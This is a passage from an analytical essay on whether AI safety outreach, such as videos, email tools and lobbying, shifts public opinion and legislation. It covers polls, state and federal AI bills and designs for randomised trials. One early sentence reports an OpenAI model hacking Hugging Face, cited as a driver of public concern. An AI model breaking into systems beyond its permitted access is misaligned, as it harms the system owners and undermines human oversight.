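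Support for restricting AI depended on what other options pollsters offered. In the Politico poll, 48% agreed that AI was advanced enough to justify pausing its development. When Quinnipiac University Poll gave people four options, 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Many people who agree to a pause when it is the only restriction offered probably want something milder. These results are more encouraging for campaigners who want safety testing than for MIRI, which wants a halt. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported safety testing even if it delayed AI.

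### Why nobody can name the cause

At least four things could have made people more worried by September: campaigns, warnings from AI company staff, incidents such as the OpenAI model that hacked Hugging Face, and the growing abilities of the AI systems people used themselves. They happened together, and each could strengthen the effect of the others. Coxon's resignation would have attracted less attention if AI were still poor at most tasks. The Hugging Face incident gave reporters a reason to take his warning seriously. Years of outreach may have given those reporters experts to call, and may even have influenced Coxon. There may therefore be no correct way to say how much of the increase in worry each one caused.

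The timing of a change in public concern helps only a little in identifying its cause. If concern had jumped on September 10, Coxon's resignation would be the obvious explanation, but most pollsters ask a question only every few months or once a year. The Politico poll came out on September 16, after both the resignation and Amodei's essay. Those two events were three days apart, so their effects would have been hard to separate even with daily polling.

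National polls are also too imprecise to measure the effect of a single video. If 5 million of the AI 2027 video's viewers were American adults, or about 2% of the adult population, and the video made one in ten of them newly concerned, national concern would rise by 0.2 percentage points, too little for an ordinary poll to detect. So neither Pew's flat figures from 2023 to 2026 nor the worry recorded in September shows whether outreach worked.

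### When do legislators follow opinion?

Political scientists have found that policy often follows public opinion in the United States, though they disagree about why. In *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy* (1983), Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro examined 357 changes in American opinion between 1935 and 1979. Where policy also changed, it moved in the same direction as opinion about two-thirds of the time, and more often when opinion had changed a lot. Chance alone would produce agreement half the time, and politicians sometimes lead opinion instead of following it.

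Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips compared 39 policies across the American states in *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012). State policy matched what the majority wanted only about half the time, but more often on issues that received more attention. Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) explains why companies do well on obscure issues. When voters aren't watching, politicians rely on people who know the subject, many of whom work for the companies concerned. Safety thresholds for AI models are a good example of an obscure issue.

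Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied 1,779 proposed policy changes in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014) and found that average citizens had almost no independent influence once they accounted for the preferences of affluent people and organised interests. Critics replied that middle-income and affluent Americans agree on most policies, so ordinary people often get what they want anyway. Either way, a favourable poll is a poor predictor of whether a policy will become law when well-funded groups oppose it.

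Experiments test voters' influence more directly. Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed more than 10,000 people in New Mexico in 2008 about a spending proposal, and sent district results to a random half of the state's House members. Those members voted more in line with their districts than the others did. Some legislators apparently didn't know what their voters wanted, and voted differently once they did. A campaign that gives lawmakers reliable local polling might therefore influence their votes without changing any voter's opinion.

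Daniel Bergan tested whether messages from the public change legislators' votes. In the experiment described in *Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?* (2009), two advocacy groups had supporters email randomly chosen New Hampshire legislators about a smoke-free workplace bill. The emails raised support for the bill by about 20 percentage points. Bergan and Richard Cole later ran an experiment in Michigan in which constituents phoned randomly chosen legislators about a bill against bullying in schools. *Call Your Legislator* (2015) reports that the calls raised the probability of a supportive vote by about 12 percentage points.

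These effects are large for such a cheap method, but Michigan has only 148 state legislators, so the true effect there could be well below 12 points. The effects are also likely to be smaller for AI. A member of New Hampshire's House represents about 3,300 people and may notice a handful of emails, whereas a member of Congress represents more than 700,000 and employs staff to sort the post. Companies are also more likely to lobby against AI regulation than against an anti-bullying bill. *The Limits of Lobbying* (2023) reports four later experiments in two state legislatures, which found no detectable effect when interest groups lobbied legislators directly. That may mean legislators care more about hearing from their own voters, or that Bergan's results were unusually large.

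ControlAI's email tool relies on the same idea as Bergan's campaigns. It has generated far more messages than either campaign, but nobody chose the recipients at random, so its effect on lawmakers' positions is unknown.

### The Senate and the state AI laws

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to reject a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, which the House had passed and large technology companies had lobbied for. The vote looks like public opinion defeating an industry. Few senators wanted to tell voters that they had protected AI companies from regulation.

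But the vote was much closer than the count suggests. Two days earlier, Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, had agreed to a compromise with Ted Cruz, the ban's main sponsor, to shorten it to five years. She withdrew after critics argued that its exceptions wouldn't adequately protect children and musicians. Without her support, the ban was likely to fail, and nearly every senator, including Cruz, then voted to remove it. Dozens of state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors had also objected to losing their powers, and governors are harder for senators of their own party to ignore than a poll on AI.

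Fear of superintelligence was only a small part of this argument, but the campaign against the ban relied on philanthropic money, according to 80,000 Hours. Donors who had accepted warnings about AI could therefore have helped preserve state laws, even though most voters in the debate cared about something else. The ban failed, but that December Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

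California's legislature passed two AI safety bills a year apart. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, in September 2024. It would have required developers of the most powerful models to take precautions against catastrophe and could have made them liable for failing to do so. In September 2025 he signed the second, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and protects employees who raise concerns.

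Public concern about AI hardly changed nationally between Newsom's veto of SB 1047 and his signing of SB 53. Polls on SB 1047 gave little guidance, because supporters and business groups described the bill differently and got opposite results. The bill and the advice Newsom received did change. After the veto, he asked a group of academics for recommendations, including Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047. Their June 2025 report favoured transparency and incident reporting. Scott Wiener, the senator behind both bills, built SB 53 around similar ideas, and Anthropic endorsed it. Public support probably made signing safer for Newsom, but expert advice and industry tolerance better explain why he signed SB 53 after vetoing SB 1047.

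Popular communication may have had an indirect effect. The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm helped sponsor SB 1047, and the attention that bill received may have made it awkward for Newsom to do nothing afterwards. If so, the failed bill helped the weaker one pass. Nobody can test this, because nobody can observe what would have happened if Wiener had never introduced SB 1047.

New York's RAISE Act shows how a bill can change after legislators approve it. The legislature passed the bill, sponsored by Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, in June 2025. Technology companies and investors then pressed Governor Kathy Hochul to weaken or reject it. She signed it in December after the sponsors agreed to bring it closer to California's law and cut the largest fines from $30 million to $3 million. Bores has a master's degree in computer science and didn't need popular videos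 to understand the subject, and voters who supported "AI safety" had little reason to follow a negotiation over penalties.

In both states, public opinion did more to get a bill started than to determine what it required. A campaign that wants strong rules would need people who stay involved through the final negotiations, when most of the audience has stopped paying attention.

### British parliamentarians

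ControlAI's work in Britain depends less on mass opinion than its videos might suggest. The group says it had briefed more than 70 parliamentarians by May 2025, and that more than a third of them went on to support its campaign publicly. Meetings were far more effective than emails, which produced an estimated one signature for every 1,000 to 2,000 sent. But parliamentarians who accept a meeting are more open to the subject than those who don't, and emails from constituents may have persuaded some of them to accept.

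The meetings seem to have worked partly because many parliamentarians knew little about AI and hadn't taken a side. The same method would work less well on a subject where parties already had firm positions.

The signatures ControlAI gathered have not yet led to a law. Labour promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto, before most of the signatories had joined the campaign, but the government had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. Backbenchers and members of the House of Lords can ask questions and propose amendments, while ministers control most of Parliament's time. The government also wanted investment from American AI companies and good relations with Washington. ControlAI may have made a future bill more likely to pass or harder to weaken, but so far the measurable result is a change in what politicians say.

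### Congress after the September warnings

Some politicians responded quickly to the warnings in September 2026. Lawmakers from both parties proposed the AI Kill Switch Act, and House Democrats asked to delay a recess to pass safeguards. Members of Congress read the news and talk to reporters, so coverage can influence them before it changes poll results.

Congress nonetheless stalled. In the survey described by Labow, 64% of adults thought AI was developing too quickly, and only 31% approved of how Trump was handling it. But few voters considered AI important enough to vote against members of Congress for inaction. Trump opposed new restrictions, and Republicans who defied him risked a primary challenge from his supporters. Members who had followed the subject closely could introduce bills, but passing them would have required leaders to give up time for a fight within their own party.

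A crisis could change this quickly, as Kobe Yank-Jacobs argued when discussing the poll Jain described. American drug regulation offers a precedent. Senator Estes Kefauver's bill to tighten the rules was struggling in Congress until July 1962, when newspapers reported how an American official had blocked the sale of thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects abroad. Congress passed the bill that October. It made companies prove that their drugs worked, but left out the price measures Kefauver had originally wanted most.

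If AI follows this pattern, outreach before a crisis might matter mainly because it ensures that someone has drafted a bill and that officials know whom to call. A poll taken before the crisis would show little of this benefit. But campaigners can use this argument to excuse any lack of results so far, and a crisis could just as easily produce a hurried law aimed at the wrong danger.

### A film with one important viewer

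A popular work can also influence policy without changing public opinion much. On November 20, 1983, about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film in which a nuclear war destroys Kansas City and leaves survivors in nearby Lawrence to die of radiation sickness. Researchers expected a large effect and prepared surveys to measure it. In *Before and After "The Day After"* (1986), William Adams and colleagues reported very little change in opinion on nuclear weapons or defence policy. Viewers already knew that nuclear war would be terrible, and the film didn't show which policy would prevent it. Right after the broadcast, the network also aired an interview in which Secretary of State George Shultz defended the government's approach.

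President Reagan had watched the film at Camp David on October 10. He wrote in his diary that it was "very effective & left me greatly depressed". The entry is unusually good evidence of a reaction, because he wrote it at the time and wasn't answering a researcher's question. It is weaker evidence of a change in policy, because Reagan also wrote that the country had to maintain its deterrent, and American missiles began arriving in West Germany three days after the broadcast.

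In January 1984, Reagan gave a more conciliatory speech about the Soviet Union, and in 1987 he signed a treaty eliminating those missiles and others like them. The film may have contributed, but Reagan had disliked nuclear weapons for years. He had also received a disturbing briefing on American war plans in autumn 1983 and learned that Soviet leaders might genuinely fear an attack. The treaty also needed a willing Soviet partner, and Mikhail Gorbachev didn't take power until 1985.

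*WarGames*, a film about a teenager who hacks into a military computer, had a more traceable effect on Reagan. After seeing it in June 1983, he asked his top general whether such a thing could happen. The general reported that the problem was much worse than Reagan had thought, and 15 months later Reagan signed a directive on computer security. Officials could investigate the president's question, and he had the authority to act on the answer.

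Joe Biden's case is similar but weaker. He watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, whose villain is a rogue AI, before signing his executive order on AI in October 2023. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that the film gave him more to worry about. By then, Biden had been meeting AI experts for months and his staff were already working on the order, so he would very probably have signed it without seeing the film.

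Reaching a powerful person doesn't guarantee the response a campaigner wants. Vice President Vance read AI 2027 in 2025, and late that year the Trump administration tried to stop states from regulating AI. Reagan, by contrast, already wanted to reduce the danger of nuclear war when he watched *The Day After*.

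## How could a campaign find out whether it works?

A campaign that addresses thousands of people can compare those who saw its video with similar people who didn't. Both groups have to be large enough that chance is unlikely to explain the difference between them. No experiment could have predicted how Reagan would respond to *The Day After*, because he was one person and experiments compare groups.

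### How many people a trial needs

Researchers usually work out the size of a trial before they start. To compare two proportions, each group needs about n people:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the share of the control group who take a given action, and p₂ is the share of viewers who take it. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so a trial of a video with no effect has a 5% chance of showing one. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so a trial has an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as expected.

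Suppose a video raises support for an AI law from 50% to 52%. The term in square brackets is then 0.4996. Dividing it by 0.02² gives 1,249, and multiplying that by 7.84 gives about 9,800 people per group. The table applies the formula to other invented cases.

| Outcome | Control group | Viewers | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing a petition | 10% | 15% | 680 |
| Supporting a law | 50% | 52% | 9,800 |
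| Supporting a law, after half the effect has faded | 50% | 51% | 39,200 |
| Applying for a course | 1 in 1,000 | 2 in 1,000 | 23,500 |
| Changing career | 1 in 100,000 | 2 in 100,000 | 2.4 million |

In the last case the video doubles the number of career changes, yet a trial of almost five million people would compare only about 24 changes with about 47. If the video added only one career change per million viewers, the safer guess for the AI 2027 video, each group would need about 165 million people, and the two groups together would be close to the population of the United States.

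Small trials can detect only very large effects. A trial comparing two groups of 50, the size of each of the Existential Risk Observatory's surveys, would reliably detect a rise from 50% to about 76%, but not a smaller one.

### Measures that stand in for careers

Since nobody can run a trial on hundreds of millions of people, a campaign has to measure something more common that happens earlier, such as applying for a course. This helps only if changes in the earlier measure predict changes in the final outcome, and they may not, even when the outcome is simple. The team behind AI in Context once used paid advertisements to test thumbnails (the still images that advertise a video) before release, but according to *How AI in Context approaches thumbnails*, the results didn't correlate well with what happened after launch.

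To measure its effect on careers, a campaign needs to track the course applicants its video attracted for long enough to see whether they finish the course and look for work. They may be less committed than ordinary applicants, and so less likely to enter the field. Suppose one in 20 ordinary applicants later works on AI safety. At that rate, a video that attracts 200 extra applicants would produce ten careers, but if only one in 200 of them stays, it produces one. 80,000 Hours had this kind of problem with its advertisements, which brought in subscribers who were less inclined to follow its advice.

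Opinion is also an intermediate measure, and researchers can test whether it predicts behaviour by recording both in the same experiment. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) did this with real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. A conversation with a persuasive AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign and raised their stated support for the petition by 0.15 standard deviations. A campaign that measured both effects for many messages could check whether the messages that shift opinion most also lead to the most signatures.

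The study also measured a more demanding action, a tedious clicking task. That result depended partly on one petition, about child poverty, and was no longer statistically significant without it. A campaign that tests only one request could therefore be misled by something peculiar to that request. The researchers also warn that it may be hard to get people to engage this much outside a paid survey.

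### Designs a campaign could use

Tracked links are the cheapest method. A creator gives each video its own web address for a course or donation page, and the organisation counts the visitors who arrive through it and records what they do next. In *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*, Trazzi suggested several comparisons that organisations could make with data they probably already hold. 80,000 Hours could check whether requests for career advice rose after Robert Miles linked to its advising service in a video about AI safety careers. ControlAI could publish how much traffic each of its collaborations with creators brought to its email tool.

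Tracking links don't count people who watch a video and search for the course a month later. An intake question, such as "Where did you first hear about us?", identifies some of them. 80,000 Hours could ask it of the more than 16,000 candidates in its headhunting database and see which ones later get jobs. But about half the people hired for the roles it recruits for were never in the database (De Santis, 2026, *80,000 Hours is hiring for 6 roles across our headhunting*).

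Links and intake questions also count people who would have applied anyway. Randomly offering people a viewing solves this problem. Researchers recruit a large group, invite a random half to watch the video, and survey everyone again weeks later. They should compare everyone they invited with everyone they didn't, whether or not the invited people watched, because those who accept are probably more interested in AI to begin with. If 60% of the invited group watch and support for a law is 1.2 points higher in that group, the effect on those who watched is about two points:

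effect on watchers = difference between groups ÷ share who watched because of the invitation

The 40% who didn't watch make the difference harder to detect. The trial would need about 27,000 people per group instead of 9,800. Paying people to finish the video would reduce the required number of participants, but they would then be watching under unusual conditions.

A campaign can also switch advertisements on in randomly chosen regions, as Perry's campaign did in Texas, and compare applications, donations or messages to legislators by postcode. This also picks up the effect of viewers talking to their neighbours. The drawback is that people in one region resemble each other, so a thousand of them provide less information than a thousand people scattered across the country. Researchers multiply the sample size by:

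1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of people they survey in each region and ρ measures how alike those people are. If ρ is 0.01 and they survey 1,000 people per region, detecting the two-point shift takes 11 times as many people, or about 108,000 per group. With only 50 people per region, it takes about 14,600. Adding regions is therefore much more useful than adding people within them. The result would apply to viewers who came through advertisements, who may respond differently from people who chose the video themselves.

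A campaign can test the effect of material that people find for themselves by randomizing the release date. It finishes a video, chooses two suitable weeks and tosses a coin to decide which week to publish it.

### A coin toss for the national news

In *How the news media activate public expression and influence national agendas*, King, Schneer and White (2017) showed that randomized experiments can be done with real journalism. They spent about three years winning the trust of news outlets and recruited 48, mostly small ones. For each experiment, two to five outlets agreed to write about the same subject within a policy area such as immigration or climate. The researchers then picked two consecutive weeks in which they expected no major news on that subject, and tossed a coin to decide which week the articles would appear.

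They did this 35 times between October 2014 and March 2016. In each experiment, the outlets published about three more articles on the policy area than they otherwise would have. Over the following week, Twitter users wrote an average of 13,166 extra posts about that area, which is about 63% of a normal day's posts, or roughly a tenth of a normal week's. The balance of opinion in the posts also moved about 2.3 percentage points towards the position the articles took.

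That shift doesn't mean anyone changed their mind, because, as King and colleagues point out, the articles may have prompted people who already held those views to speak up. The experiment also measured posts, which are several steps away from a law, and none of its 11 policy areas was AI. But the experiment is strong evidence that a few small outlets can change what people discuss in public, and that researchers can measure the change without controlling what journalists write.

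Although millions of people could have seen the articles, each experiment counted as a single observation, because the whole country was in either a publication week or a control week. Because observations were so expensive, King and colleagues didn't fix their number in advance. They analysed the results after each experiment and stopped once the effect had been statistically significant three times in a row. Repeated checking makes a false positive more likely, so they also ran their stopping rule on 10,000 simulated datasets with no real effect to see how often it would wrongly find one. A campaign that stops its trial as soon as the results look good, without a check like this, will tend to overestimate its effect.

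AI safety channels could copy the design by preparing videos on one subject and flipping a coin to decide which of two weeks to release them in. But YouTube videos attract viewers for longer than news articles attract readers. Page views of the articles fell by 96% between the first day and the sixth, so one week's articles barely affected the next week. The AI 2027 video had 5.1 million views when 80,000 Hours published its review in 2025, and 8.9 million that December. If the videos came out in the first week, people would still be discovering them during the control week, and the comparison would understate their effect.

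Longer gaps between the two periods would help, and so would releasing translated versions in different countries in a random order. The second option fits 80,000 Hours' existing plans. Its advertisement for a video operations manager, *Open position* (2026), mentions reaching viewers on Chinese platforms such as Bilibili and WeChat.

### What is under way

AI in Context already runs randomised experiments to see which thumbnails get more clicks. YouTube lets creators show different thumbnails to different viewers, and the team makes dozens for each video, mostly after release. A test takes about six hours because the results often shift between the third and sixth hours, then tend to settle. These experiments help a video reach more people, but they don't measure what viewers do afterwards.

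The team has apparently not settled on a measure of what its videos achieve. In December 2025, Messinger wrote that it had no end metric, called this its biggest open question and hoped to share an answer within a quarter or two. In March 2026, 80,000 Hours judged its job board by surveying employers, but for its latest video it reported only views and a recommendation from Hank Green. The job advertisement in May cited views and a Webby, an internet award, as evidence of the channel's success. Messinger had not announced a measure in her public comments by late October. The organisation may use one internally, but outsiders can't yet use it to judge the channel.

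Its podcast has a similar gap. In August 2026, De Santis listed "evaluating episode impact" among projects that "currently fall between the cracks", and the organisation was hiring someone to take them on.

The viewer-minute formula relies on personal judgments of a video's quality. *Measuring the Epistemic Cost-Effectiveness of AI Safety Content*, a student's independent project, proposed calibrating it with watch parties and viewer ratings. The project raised $6,060 on Manifund, and the student withdrew $6,000 in early 2026. By then they had become an AI governance researcher, and their profile showed no results in December. Ratings from many viewers would be better than one person's opinion, but they wouldn't show that highly rated minutes lead to more action.

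### A plan for one video

A 20-minute video about AI risk might end by inviting viewers to apply for a course, donate or write to their legislator. Its makers could test each request separately. Before releasing the video, they should publish what they will measure and when, so that they can't later pick whichever number looks best.

| Outcome | Groups | Main measure | Smallest change the trial would reliably detect |
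|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 250,000 newsletter subscribers who hear about the video at once, and 250,000 who hear three months later | Applications to AI safety courses within three months | From 250 applicants to about 317 |
| Donors | 100 regions with advertisements for the video, and 100 without | First-time donors to partner charities within a year | From 100 donors to about 144 |
| Policy support | 2,000 people paid to watch the video, and 2,000 paid to watch another documentary | Messages to legislators, when invited to write a month later | From 3% of people to about 5% |

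The newsletter trial would cost almost nothing, because an organisation with as many subscribers as 80,000 Hours would only have to delay half its emails. Some subscribers in the second group would find the video on their own, which would shrink the difference between the groups. If the trial found 67 extra applicants and one in 20 of them later joined the field, the video would have produced about three careers through the newsletter. That is too few to distinguish from chance, so the makers should also compare how many people in each group finish a course, and ask all the applicants two years later where they work.

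The trial counts donors instead of dollars because a single gift of $10 million would outweigh all the others. The makers could ask anyone who gives more than $10,000 when and why they first considered giving. Their answers could show how a video reaches a rich donor, but not how often. The figure of 144 assumes that donors decide independently. If some regions are much more generous than others, the trial would need a bigger increase.

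The policy trial allows for a fifth of participants dropping out before the follow-up, and at $6 a person it would cost $24,000. It could also detect a five-point rise in support for a particular bill. Detecting a two-point rise would take about 24,500 people and cost $147,000, nearly as much as the AI 2027 video cost to make.

To learn whether the messages influence Congress, the campaign could ask supporters in a random half of the 435 House districts to write to their representatives, then compare how many representatives in each half sponsor the bill. Even with every district included, the trial would reliably detect an effect only if the messages roughly doubled the share of representatives who sponsor the bill, from 10% to 20%.
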